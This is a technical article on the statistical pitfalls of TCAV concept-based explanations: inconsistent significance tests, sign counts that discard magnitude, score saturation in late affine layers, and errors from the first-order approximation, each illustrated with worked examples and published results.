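# Statistical pitfalls in TCAV significance testing

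## What TCAV measures and what its significance test is for

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) explains a trained neural network in terms of ideas people already have. Many older explanation methods assign an importance to each pixel of an image, which people rarely find meaningful. With TCAV, a researcher picks a concept such as "striped", collects pictures that show it, and computes how often a small step towards that concept raises the network's score for a class such as "zebra". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* and applied it to two widely used image classifiers and a network that grades diabetic eye disease. Some of their findings matched common sense, such as the importance of the colour red for fire engines. They also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", which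 is the sort of result an auditor looks for.

TCAV uses random sampling at an early step, so a striking score can arise by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore added a significance test, and later users of TCAV have kept one, though not always the same one. How much a passing result means depends on what the test compares, and published descriptions of that comparison differ.

### From striped pictures to a score

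An image classifier computes its answer in layers. The analyst chooses one layer, $l$, and splits the network there into two functions. The first, $f_l$, turns an input $x$ into its activation, the vector of numbers the network computes at that layer. The second, $h_{l,k}$, turns the activation into the logit of class $k$, the network's raw score for that class before conversion to a probability.

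The analyst next needs two sets of pictures. The concept set holds examples of the concept, here photographs of striped things, and the random set holds pictures drawn at random. The analyst feeds both sets through $f_l$ and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. The classifier separates them with a flat boundary, the many-dimensional version of a line between two clouds of dots. The concept activation vector (CAV), written $v$, is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the concept side. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) lists support vector machines, logistic regression and the difference between the two groups' average activations as ways to compute it. None of this changes the network, and "striped" need not be among the classes it learned.

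The zebras only come in now. They are the class inputs, the inputs of the class under study, and for each of them the analyst computes a sensitivity, the rate at which the zebra logit changes as the activation moves along the CAV:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ is the direction in which the zebra logit rises fastest. Li, in *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter, puts the sign geometrically: the sensitivity is positive when the gradient and the CAV are less than 90 degrees apart, and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart. The TCAV score is then a simple count, the fraction of class inputs $X_k$ with a positive sensitivity:

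$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A score near 1 means that a step towards stripes raises the zebra logit for nearly every zebra image. A score near 0 is also a strong relation, because the step lowers the logit for nearly every image. A score near 0.5 means that the effect has no consistent direction.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers: a layer with only two activations, and five zebra photographs.

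| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity with CAV (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity with CAV (0.28, 0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | +2.0 | +1.52 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | +0.2 | −0.20 |
| C | (−1, 2) | +1.0 | +1.64 |
| D | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | −0.82 |
| E | (3, 0.5) | +2.2 | +1.32 |
| **TCAV score** | | **4/5 = 0.8** | **3/5 = 0.6** |

For photograph A, the sensitivity to the first CAV is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.8. Photograph B, at +0.2, counts as much as photograph E, at +2.2, because the score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity.

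The last column shows what might happen if the analyst repeated the work with the same striped pictures and a fresh random set. The classifier draws a slightly different boundary, the CAV turns by about 21 degrees, the sign for photograph B changes, and the score falls to 0.6. A run is one training of a CAV with a fresh random set, together with the resulting TCAV score. The multi-run score is the average over several runs, here 0.7. A real class has many more than five inputs, so one photograph matters less, but the score is still unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a practitioner may well get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so reach opposite conclusions about the same concept in the same model.

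### The original test

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a specific claim that the data might refute, usually that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way. The researcher fixes a threshold α in advance, often 0.05 or 0.01, and rejects the null hypothesis when p falls below it.

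A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. When a test's assumptions hold, its false positive rate is α. With TCAV, the error to worry about is declaring a concept significant when the null hypothesis *of interest* is true, and much of the problem comes from testing a different null hypothesis. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Other things equal, more observations increase power.

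A t-test applies this scheme to averages. It divides the gap between the observed average and the value expected under the null hypothesis by the standard error, an estimate of how far such an average strays by chance. For $n$ runs whose scores have average $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation $s$, the statistic for a comparison with 0.5 is

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

and in a two-sided test a large gap in either direction counts against the null hypothesis. To take invented numbers again, ten runs that average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1 give a t of about 6.3, and a p-value well under 0.001.

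In the test that Kim and colleagues described, the researcher trains not one CAV but many, "typically 500", each against a new batch of random examples. The researcher then runs a two-sided t-test on the resulting TCAV scores, with the null hypothesis that the TCAV score is 0.5. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the concept counts as significantly related to the class prediction. Kim and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold α by the number $m$ of hypotheses tested. They set $m = 2$, so with α at 0.05, p would have to be below 0.025. Their description of the test does not name the two hypotheses.

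Kim and colleagues worried about what they called a meaningless CAV. A linear classifier returns a boundary for any two sets of images. If both sets are random photographs, the analyst still gets a vector, a sensitivity for every zebra image, and a score computed from those sensitivities that doesn't look wrong. High accuracy on the training images doesn't rule this out, because with a hundred images and a layer of several thousand activations, a boundary that separates the sets perfectly almost always exists, however arbitrary the sets. Kim and colleagues reasoned that a meaningful concept should give consistent scores from run to run, and presumably expected the scores for a meaningless one to scatter around 0.5.

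The TCAV paper gave only weak evidence that the filter works. In one layer of GoogleNet, one of the two image classifiers, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras, and the test removed it. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept. Those are the results one would hope for, but the judgment that "dotted" was spurious rests on common sense about zebras, since nobody independently checked what the network used in that layer. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) later reported a 100% false positive rate for TCAV's t-test.

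### A second test under the same name

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) used a different test in *Explaining Explainability*. They trained 30 CAVs for each concept, using the same concept set but a different random set each time. They did the same for random concepts, which are sets of random inputs treated as if they were concept sets. They then compared the two groups' average TCAV scores with a two-sided Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, and counted a concept as meaningful if p was under 0.01.

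This test replaces the fixed value of 0.5 with the average score of the random concepts, which Nicolson and colleagues say is often very close to 0.5. When it isn't, the two tests can disagree. Suppose random concepts average 0.62 for some class and layer, and "striped" also averages 0.62, with little variation between runs. "Striped" is then significant when tested against 0.5 but not when compared with the random concepts.

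Oddly, most later descriptions attribute the second kind of test to Kim and colleagues. Nicolson and colleagues do so, as does Li, who recommends at least ten random sets. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) likewise describes a two-sided t-test between concept scores and the scores of a random control group. The likely explanation is the code that Kim and colleagues published, in which the plotting function `plot_results()` passes the random scores and the concept scores to SciPy's `ttest_ind`. The code therefore compares two groups, as the later descriptions say, and never tests against 0.5.

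The plotting function does not run Welch's test because it leaves `equal_var` at its default. According to SciPy's documentation, `ttest_ind` assumes equal variances unless the user sets `equal_var=False`, which makes it perform Welch's test. The plotting function also uses a threshold of 0.05 and applies no Bonferroni correction.

| Version | Concept scores compared with | Form of the test | Threshold |
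|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, paper | the fixed value 0.5 | two-sided t-test, typically 500 runs | α/2 |
| Kim and colleagues, public code | scores of random concepts | two-sided t-test that assumes equal variances | 0.05 |
| Nicolson and colleagues | scores of random concepts | two-sided Welch's t-test, 30 CAVs per concept | 0.01 |

The choice between the last two forms can change the p-value considerably. One example in the SciPy documentation compares 500 numbers with 100 numbers from a distribution that has the same mean and twice the standard deviation. The default test gives p = 0.052, just above the usual threshold, and Welch's test gives p = 0.19. The two tests nearly agree when the groups are the same size, so the default is riskiest for an analyst who has many more random scores than concept scores.

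The same code has two smaller traps. The bar charts put an asterisk on concepts that failed the test, the reverse of the usual convention. The sample call in the repository's instructions sets the number of random experiments to 2, far fewer than 500, presumably to keep the demonstration short.

### Three questions that one p-value can seem to settle

Li reproduces a zebra example from the repository, with 50 images in each set, ten random sets and a threshold of 0.05. "Striped" and "zigzagged" pass and "dotted" fails, and Li takes this to mean that stripes and zigzags both help the model identify zebras. Most people wouldn't name zigzags as a zebra's distinguishing feature. The network may respond to zigzags, or the CAV may have picked up the sharp, repeated edges that zigzag pictures share with striped ones. Neither version of the test can distinguish these explanations, because the claim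 that a model uses a concept combines three questions.

**Is the direction reproducible?** It is if another random set would have led to much the same CAV and the same score. This is the question that the test against 0.5 comes closest to answering, but the test uses only the scores, not the vectors. In the five-zebra illustration, the CAVs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both give a score of 0.8, although they are 53 degrees apart and a different photograph has the negative sensitivity in each case. A perfectly stable CAV can also fail the test. If it raises the logit for half the zebras and lowers it for the other half, it scores 0.5 every time. Also, only the random set changes between runs, so if every picture in the concept set happens to show a striped shirt, each run will reproduce a direction for striped shirts.

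To test whether a concept's direction differs from a meaningless one, the analyst has to know what scores meaningless directions get for the same class and layer. Those scores form the reference distribution. The value 0.5 is at best a guess at the centre of that distribution and contains no information about its width. Random concepts provide data on both, so comparing the concept's scores with theirs is a better starting point than comparing them with 0.5, whether or not a t-test is the right way to use those data.

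A significant TCAV score does not establish that the model relies on the concept the label names, because the label comes from the analyst, who chose the pictures and called them "striped". Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled when it also separates pictures with and without a second concept. They point out that its TCAV score then includes the effect of the second concept, but nothing in the score reveals this. To study the problem, they built Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. In one version, every triangle is red and no other shape is. A network trained on those images need not represent "red" and "triangle" separately, and a significant score for "red" could equally be reported as a score for "triangle".

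Evidence of how much a network relies on a concept has to come from outside the significance test. Kim and colleagues provided some by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption written into each picture, varying how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions and measured accuracy, which showed roughly how much each network had relied on the picture and on the caption. For cabs and cucumbers, the two classes they reported, the TCAV scores for the "image" and "caption" concepts closely tracked that measure. This is decent support for TCAV when the competing concepts are as different as a photograph and a printed word.

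Clinical concepts are harder to separate. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers that each detected one known feature of skin lesions, then checked whether TCAV recovered that feature. TCAV passed for a classifier if, in at least 6 of 8 settings, the target concept had the highest average score and that score differed significantly from those of random CAVs. Their implementation passed for 11 of 16 classifiers and failed for all four that used a vision transformer, a newer network design.

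An earlier classifier in the same study passed TCAV as a detector of "blue-whitish veil", its training target, because its scores differed significantly from those of random CAVs. But "veil" was a doubtful name for what it had learned. The two groups of training images differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil label, against 1.22 in vascular structures. Rahman and colleagues call the pass circular because the concept set came from the same labels as the training target, so it also carried the difference in vascular structures.

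## Reading the score: lost magnitude and saturation

Because the TCAV score counts only signs, a concept with a trivial effect can outrank one with a large effect. In the last layers of many image classifiers, a run can also only produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, however many photographs the analyst uses. Both problems arise before significance testing, and a test that uses only the scores can't correct them.

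### What the count leaves out

Suppose an analyst compares two concepts on the same 100 zebra photographs. The numbers are invented.

| Concept | Sensitivities | TCAV score | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "grassy" | +0.001 on all 100 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| "striped" | +5 on 60, −0.1 on 40 | 0.6 | 2.96 |

The TCAV score ranks "grassy" above "striped", although "striped" is nearly 3,000 times stronger by mean sensitivity. More photographs wouldn't help, because a sensitivity of +0.001 on each of 10,000 photographs also gives a score of 1.0. The original t-test would favour the wrong concept too. The score for "grassy" is 0.5 away from the null value of 0.5, while the score for "striped" is only 0.1 away, so if both concepts have the same number of runs and the same spread of scores across runs, the t statistic for "grassy" is five times as large.

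The sign of a sensitivity as small as +0.001 can also change between runs, which switches the input between counting fully and not counting at all. *α-TCAV* (2026) describes this problem mathematically as a discontinuity in the count at zero and proposes a smoothed score.

Kim and colleagues noted that a metric could account for magnitude instead, and they defended the count as easy to interpret across a whole class. That defence is reasonable if the question is how consistently a concept raises the logit. But they also presented TCAV as a way to quantify how important a concept is to a classification, which a count of signs doesn't measure.

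*Visual-TCAV* (2024) tested the difference in a controlled experiment with networks trained on pictures with and without added tags. For the network trained without tags, TCAV gave high scores to the pictured objects and neutral or negative scores to the tags, as it should. For the other networks, it gave high scores to both, although a fall in accuracy indicated that objects and tags contributed very different amounts. This result is less favorable to TCAV than that of the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues. *Visual-TCAV* isn't a neutral source, because it proposes a rival method that uses the size of the gradients, but the failure it reports is the one we would expect from the zebra arithmetic.

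### Using the size of the sensitivities

The obvious repair is to average the sensitivities themselves:

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} S(x)$$

Some researchers already use raw sensitivities. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark from 2,299 restaurant reviews. They paid people to rewrite each review so that only one aspect changed, such as food quality, then tested how well explanation methods predicted the resulting change in a classifier's output. A count over a whole class can't predict the effect of one edit to one review, so they adapted TCAV to return the raw sensitivity of every output class for each review. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) also uses the usual score alongside a raw measure, whose neutral value is 0 instead of 0.5.

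Estimating the size of an effect doesn't by itself make an explanation accurate. All the methods that Abraham and colleagues compared do this, and most of them failed to beat a simple baseline.

A mean sensitivity also has no natural unit. It measures the change in the logit per unit of distance in activation space, and a unit of distance means something different in every layer. Suppose an engineer multiplies all the activations of one layer by 10 and divides the weights that read them by 10. The network's outputs stay the same, but the gradient at that layer shrinks to a tenth of its size. With a CAV of length 1, the mean sensitivity shrinks by the same factor, while the sign of each sensitivity and the TCAV score don't change. An analyst who finds a mean of 0.3 in one layer and 3 in another therefore can't conclude that the concept matters more in the second.

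Comparisons between networks have the same problem. As a negative control for their melanoma study, Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier on shuffled diagnoses, so it had no real link between image and disease to learn. Its logits had a standard deviation of only 0.12 on real test images, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the genuine melanoma classifiers. Another of their methods edits an image and records the change in the logit. The largest effect it found in the control was only 0.023 times the typical largest effect in the melanoma classifiers. Dividing each network's effects by the standard deviation of its logits raised this ratio to 0.47, so much of the apparent difference came from the scale of the outputs.

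The mean is also sensitive to outliers. If 99 photographs have a sensitivity of −0.1 and one has +20, the mean is about +0.10, so a single photograph makes it positive. The TCAV score is 0.01, which describes the class much better. A median resists outliers, but it hides a strong effect on a minority of inputs. Neither the mean nor the count can distinguish a concept with a sensitivity of +5 on half the photographs and −5 on the other half from one that has no effect, but a histogram of the sensitivities can.

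Software adds a trap of its own. Captum, a library of explanation methods for networks built with the PyTorch toolkit, returns two numbers for each concept, `sign_count` and `magnitude`. The first is the ordinary TCAV score. For the second, the documentation page, Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, gives this formula:

$$\text{magnitude} = \frac{\text{sum of the positive sensitivities}}{\text{sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities}}$$

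The published source code computes the plain mean instead. For the two invented concepts, the documented formula gives 1.0 for "grassy" and 300/304, or 0.987, for "striped". "Grassy" still comes first because the formula computes a share, which cancels the overall scale. The mean gives 0.001 for "grassy" and 2.96 for "striped". In the documentation's sample output, the two magnitudes in each pair add up to 1, so that output follows the formula. Means for two opposite CAVs would add up to 0. A magnitude that is negative or above 1 is a mean.

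The mean that Captum returns is also hard to compare between concepts. Kim and colleagues defined sensitivity with a CAV of length 1, but the Captum code multiplies the gradients by the classifier's weights without rescaling them. Larger classifier weights alone can therefore give a concept a larger magnitude. The sign count isn't affected, because lengthening a vector doesn't change the sign of its product with a gradient.

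### Why late layers score exactly 0 or 1

A function is affine if it is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, proved that if everything after the chosen layer is affine, the sensitivity is the same for every input and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The proof is short. Write the class logit as a function of the activation $a$, with weights $w_k$ and constant $b_k$:

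$$h_{l,k}(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$$

The gradient of this function is $w_k$, whatever the value of $a$. Every input therefore has the same sensitivity:

$$S(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v = w_k \cdot v$$

The score is 1 if $w_k \cdot v$ is positive, because every class input then counts, and 0 otherwise.

In the illustration with five zebra photographs, the scores could be 0.8 and 0.6 because each photograph had its own gradient. If the rest of the network had been affine, all five photographs would have had the same gradient, say (2, 1). Every photograph would then have had a sensitivity of +2.0 for the first CAV and +1.52 for the second, so both scores would have been 1. Pictures of cucumbers or random noise would have given the same sensitivities for the zebra logit.

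The condition sounds restrictive, but many standard image classifiers meet it well before the final weights. Their last convolutional block, the last group of layers that still keeps track of position in the image, outputs a grid of numbers for each of many channels. Average pooling then replaces each grid with its mean, and a final layer takes a weighted sum of the means. With $P$ positions in the grid and $a_{c,p}$ for the activation of channel $c$ at position $p$, the logit is

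$$h = b + \sum_c w_c \, \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} a_{c,p}, \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial a_{c,p}} = \frac{w_c}{P}$$

The gradient is also constant at the output of the last convolutional block, so an analyst who picks that layer gets a score of 0 or 1, as with the pooled layer. Some networks put dropout between the pooling and the final weights. Dropout switches activations off at random during training but leaves them unchanged at test time, so the score is still 0 or 1.

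Text classifiers can have this problem too. RoBERTa, a language model that Aslam and colleagues tested, ends in a small classification head that isn't affine as a whole. They chose the dropout layer inside that head because only affine steps follow it.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* had made the same observation in an appendix in 2021. It subtracts 0.5 from the score, so that 0 means no effect, and notes that the absolute value of this centred score is always 0.5 if the rest of the network is linear. It also reports that the absolute value grew steadily as the chosen layer approached the output, and attributes this to the rest of the network becoming more nearly linear. So when someone plots TCAV scores by layer to find where a network "learns" a concept, a rise from 0.7 in the middle to 1.0 near the end may only reflect how little non-linear computation is left.

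Rahman and colleagues observed saturation in two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, where every run at the last layers they tested scored exactly 0 or 1. When they ran Captum on the last layers of their networks, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. The exceptions probably came from the vision transformers, where a non-affine normalisation step follows the last block.

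Their control, a classifier trained on shuffled diagnoses, suggests how saturation can affect an audit. For each concept, they took the gap between its average score and the average for random concepts. They then divided the control's largest gap by the median of the melanoma classifiers' largest gaps. This ratio should be small if the method responds to what a network has learned, and they had set a limit of 0.25. It was 0.65 in the middle layers and 0.90 in the last layers, where the control looked almost as sensitive to medical concepts as the real classifiers. The result comes from only one control network. The middle layers also exceeded the limit, so saturation can't be the whole explanation.

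### Saturation in a published table

An average TCAV score can look ordinary even when individual runs are saturated. Aslam and colleagues trained classifiers to tell blonde from non-blonde hair on CelebA, a collection of face photographs in which about 99.35% of the people with blonde hair wear no necktie. A network might well learn to treat a necktie as a sign of non-blonde hair. To test this, they trained 30 CAVs per layer on pictures with and without neckties and computed the TCAV score for the non-blonde class. The next table gives some of their results for CAVs from a support vector machine (SVM). For comparison, the third column gives the largest standard deviation possible for 30 scores between 0 and 1 with the same mean.

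| Network and layer | Score, mean ± standard deviation | Largest possible standard deviation | Reconstructed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, Mixed_7c | 0.533 ± 0.507 | 0.507 | 16 ones, 14 zeros |
| ResNet-50, layer4.2 | 0.967 ± 0.183 | 0.183 | 29 ones, 1 zero |
| ResNet-50, layer4.0 | 0.960 ± 0.136 | 0.199 | some scores in between |
| DenseNet-121, denselayer16 | 0.452 ± 0.340 | 0.506 | some scores in between |
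| All three networks, average pooling | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0 | 30 ones |

Aslam and colleagues don't list the individual runs. The last two columns are a reconstruction from their published means and standard deviations, but it leaves little room for error. Among $n$ scores between 0 and 1 with mean $p$, the standard deviation is largest when every score is 0 or 1, and it is then

$$s_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}\,p(1-p)}$$

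For Mixed_7c and layer4.2, the published figure equals this maximum to three decimals, so practically every run must have scored 0 or 1. Both layers feed directly into average pooling. The other two rows fall well short of the maximum, as expected, because non-linear steps follow those layers. In DenseNet-121, for example, a step between denselayer16 and the pooling replaces negative values with zero. The same check works on any published table that gives the mean, the standard deviation and the number of runs.

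The score of 0.533 for Mixed_7c is the proportion of runs in which a step towards "necktie" raised the non-blonde logit. In 16 of the 30 runs, the step raised the logit for every photograph, and in the other 14 it raised it for none. The score therefore measures the instability of the CAV across runs. It does not mean that the step raises the logit for 53% of the photographs and lowers it for the rest.

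The score jumps from 0.533 at Mixed_7c to 1.000 at the pooled layer because the CAV changes, not because the concept emerges in between. Pooling only takes averages, and the gradient is constant on both sides of it. The SVM had to find the CAV among far more activations before pooling than after it.

The discrepancy disappears when Aslam and colleagues compute the CAV with SignalCAV, a method from *Navigating Neural Space* that for two groups amounts to the difference between their average activations. SignalCAV scored 1.000 ± 0.000 in every layer they reported for this concept. They take such results as evidence that SignalCAV is more stable than an SVM, which seems right, and that the late layers agree with one another. At the last block, that agreement is partly a result of algebra. Averaging over positions and subtracting the group means gives the same vector in either order, so with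 the same pictures the two layers must produce the same sign.

### What a score of 1.0 means in a saturated layer

In a layer where sensitivities vary between inputs, a score of 1.0 on 200 photographs means that 200 separate gradients all had a positive dot product with the concept vector $v$. In a saturated layer, every photograph gives the same sensitivity, $w_k \cdot v$, so a score of 1.0 means only that this one number is positive.

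A meaningless direction will often score 1 too. Suppose an analyst draws two random sets of equal size from the same pool and calls one of them the concept. Swapping the labels reverses the CAV and turns a score of 1 into 0. Both labellings are equally likely, so a random concept scores 1 in half of all single runs. Random concepts' scores pile up at 0 and 1, with none near the 0.5 that people expect from a meaningless concept.

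Saturation also produces ties. If five concepts all score 1.0, they can't be ranked by score. In their own implementation, Rahman and colleagues broke ties by the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the CAV. Captum doesn't return that cosine, so with Captum they used the arbitrary order in which the concepts were listed. This affected two of the settings for one of their control classifiers.

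The t-test is undefined when such scores don't vary. The 29 ones and single zero reconstructed for ResNet-50 give $t = 14$ against the null value of 0.5, but if the zero were a one, the standard deviation would be 0 and the formula would divide by zero. A comparison with random concepts has the same problem if their scores don't vary either. Aslam and colleagues report that the standard deviation and p-value for SignalCAV on CelebA both average 0.000, in ResNet-50 and in Inception-v3. Those p-values are presumably what the software returned when it divided by zero. They look like overwhelming evidence, even though each run contributed only one sign.

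Aslam and colleagues consider the constant sensitivity an advantage because one dot product replaces computing a gradient for every photograph. They recommend computing TCAV at the layer just before the final weights whenever the layer of interest is among the last five. This saves time, but the score contains the least information at that layer.

An analyst who wants to keep using a layer where the gradient is the same for every input can report $w_k \cdot v$, or the cosine between the two vectors, next to the same quantity for random concepts. The usual objection about outliers doesn't apply, since every input has the same value. The alternative is to use an earlier layer with non-linear steps after it. An analyst can check a layer by computing the gradient of the class logit there for a few different photographs. If the gradients are identical, every run at that layer will score 0 or 1.

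## Checking the linear approximation

A TCAV score of 0.9 for "striped" on zebras means that the zebra logit's sensitivity to the concept is positive for 90% of the photographs. Each sensitivity is a derivative, so it only describes an infinitely small step from the photograph's existing activation. Most readers will assume the score means that adding stripes would raise the logit for 90% of the photographs, but a step large enough to add a visible amount of the concept can have a different effect, even in the opposite direction.

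### A concept that matters and scores 0

Let $t$ be the distance moved along the CAV, and suppose the zebra logit changes by

$$h(t) = -0.01t + 5\max(0,\ t - 0.5)$$

The numbers are invented. Near $t = 0$ the second term is zero, so the derivative is −0.01, and linear extrapolation gives a drop of 0.01 in the logit for a step of 1. The step actually raises the logit by 2.49, because the second term contributes 2.5 at $t = 1$. If every zebra photograph behaves like this, every sensitivity is negative and the TCAV score is 0. An analyst would conclude that stripes count against "zebra", even though a full step towards stripes raises the logit for every photograph.

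Many networks are built from ReLUs, units whose output is zero until the input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. A unit whose input is below the threshold contributes nothing to the gradient, even if a small increase in that input would activate it.

In general, the effect of a step is the derivative's prediction plus a remainder:

$$h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + tv) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) = t\,S(x) + R(t)$$

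The remainder $R(t)$ is the first-order error, which is 2.50 in the example at $t = 1$. The derivative can also mislead when its sign is correct. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds* that a high derivative could mean the predicted probability rises from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

The linear approximation of the logit has no error in the saturated late layers, because everything after them is affine. An analyst who moves to an earlier layer to avoid saturation therefore has to consider the first-order error.

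### Why more runs don't help

Using a new random set changes the CAV's direction slightly, but the derivative is still taken at the same activations, with the same units inactive. The first-order error is therefore nearly the same in every run, so averaging the runs removes the noise but leaves this error.

Suppose 30 runs in the zebra example have an average TCAV score of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The average is then about 88 standard errors below 0.5. With 120 runs and the same average and spread, it is about 175 standard errors below, so the evidence for the wrong conclusion looks twice as strong.

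Changing the null hypothesis doesn't reveal the error in the linear approximation, because the scores from random concepts and permutation tests are also computed from derivatives. These tests can correctly show that the concept's derivatives differ from those of a meaningless direction. To find this error, the analyst has to measure how the output changes after a finite step along the concept direction or a real change to the input.

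### A comparison with real image edits

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* proposed such a measurement in 2021 under the name Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV). RCAV moves the activation a fixed distance $t$ along a CAV of length 1 and records the change in $P_k$, the probability that the rest of the network gives to class $k$:

$$\Delta(x) = P_k(f_l(x) + tv) - P_k(f_l(x))$$

The network computes this probability from the logits with a function called softmax. The main experiments used $t = 10$.

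To test whether RCAV was more accurate than TCAV, the researchers built two datasets in which they could edit the concept directly in the image. The first, Biased CAMELYON16, consists of microscope images of lymph node tissue. They raised the contrast of only the cancerous tissue, so that the network could learn to use contrast as a sign of cancer. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3%, which is almost invisible, and recorded how much the prediction changed. For the second, Textured Fashion MNIST, they replaced the surfaces of clothes in small pictures with textures: spirals for T-shirts, zigzags for other shirts, and dots and stripes for everything else. They edited these images by blending textures, for example by moving a T-shirt's spirals 10% of the way towards zigzags.

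A good score should rank the images in the same order as the edits do. The table gives the percentage of image pairs that each method ordered correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

| Dataset and layer | RCAV | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Biased CAMELYON16, Conv2d 3b (main result) | 92% | 45% |
| Biased CAMELYON16, Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% |
| Biased CAMELYON16, Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% |
| Biased CAMELYON16, Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% |
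| Textured Fashion MNIST | 64% | 53% |

For the main result, the paper also reports Kendall's tau, a rank correlation from −1 to 1, as 0.85 for RCAV and −0.09 for TCAV. This is hardly separate evidence, because without ties tau is twice the proportion of correctly ordered pairs, minus 1.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* concludes from its main result that TCAV's explanations of single images are no better than random. But that result comes from the layer where TCAV performed worst. At the other three layers, reported only in the appendix, TCAV ordered 68 to 70% of pairs correctly. RCAV still did better at those layers, but by 14 to 21 percentage points, compared with 47 at the worst layer.

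The paper blames TCAV's failure on the first-order approximation, and I don't think its own data support that very well.

 The appendix reports the same test with different step sizes:

| Step size | Average change in probability | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 91% |

A step of 0.1 should be close to a derivative, yet it ordered 81% of pairs correctly in the layer where TCAV ordered 45% correctly. Up to a step of 10, the average change also grew in proportion to the step, as it would if the network were linear. Responses to individual images may still be nonlinear, and the longer step did improve the ordering, but most of the gap with TCAV must have a cause other than nonlinearity.

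The likely explanation is that RCAV changed the output as well as the step. The real edits were measured in probabilities, which can barely move when the network is already almost certain about an image. RCAV's score reflects this, but the TCAV score in this comparison was the cosine between the gradient and the CAV, which discards the gradient's length and so misses the effect. Testing the derivative of the probability would separate the effect of changing the output from that of changing the step.

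Recent work on TCAV has mostly kept the derivative. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) defines sensitivity as the limit of a shrinking step, *α-TCAV* builds its smoothed score on derivatives, and Aslam and colleagues combine derivatives with a t-test. Reference data for checking the linear approximation are becoming cheaper, at least for text classifiers. *LIBERTy* (2026) sets out an explicit causal model of how a text is generated and uses a language model to produce versions with one concept changed, which Abraham and colleagues had to pay people to write.

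### Taking a real step

An analyst can check the approximation without editing any images by adding $tv$ to each class input's activation, running the rest of the network, and counting how often the logit rises. If the signs of the logit changes often disagree with those of the derivatives, the TCAV score doesn't describe the effect of a step of that size.

The step size is hard to choose. In the zebra example, the logit falls for any step shorter than about 0.501 and rises for any longer one, so the finite-step score is 0 or 1 depending on the size, and an analyst who tries several sizes can report whichever result is more interesting. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* recommends a size that changes the probabilities by 0.001 to 0.1, the range seen in its own benchmarks. An analyst could instead use the average distance between the concept set and the random set along the CAV, which has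 a clearer meaning, and fix it before looking at any scores.

Large steps can also produce activations that no real input would. The best evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a concept direction to a language model's activations to change what it writes. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified model and then tested eleven real ones. As the step grew, the probability of most words rose to a peak and then fell, and their theory predicts a different peak for each prompt. The sign of a finite-step change can therefore flip as the step grows, and no single step size will suit every input.

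They also proved that with a large enough step, the output of a standard transformer no longer depends on the prompt. A finite-step score with a step that large would only compare each input's original output with the same constant. The proof relies on a normalisation step that many image classifiers lack, but those classifiers also have no guarantee of behaving sensibly far from real activations.

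One way to judge whether a step is realistic is to turn the shifted activations back into an image and look at it. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025), a preliminary study, could do this for chest X-rays because it computed CAVs inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it with a decoder. An ordinary classifier has no decoder, so its users would have to train one.

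### Adding up derivatives along a path

Schrouff and colleagues replaced the single derivative with an average over many points. Their method starts from a baseline activation $a'$, such as that of a black image, and follows a straight line to the activation of the actual input, $a = f_l(x)$:

$$\text{ICS}(x) = \big[(a - a') \cdot v\big] \int_0^1 \nabla P_k\big(a' + u(a - a')\big) \cdot v \; du$$

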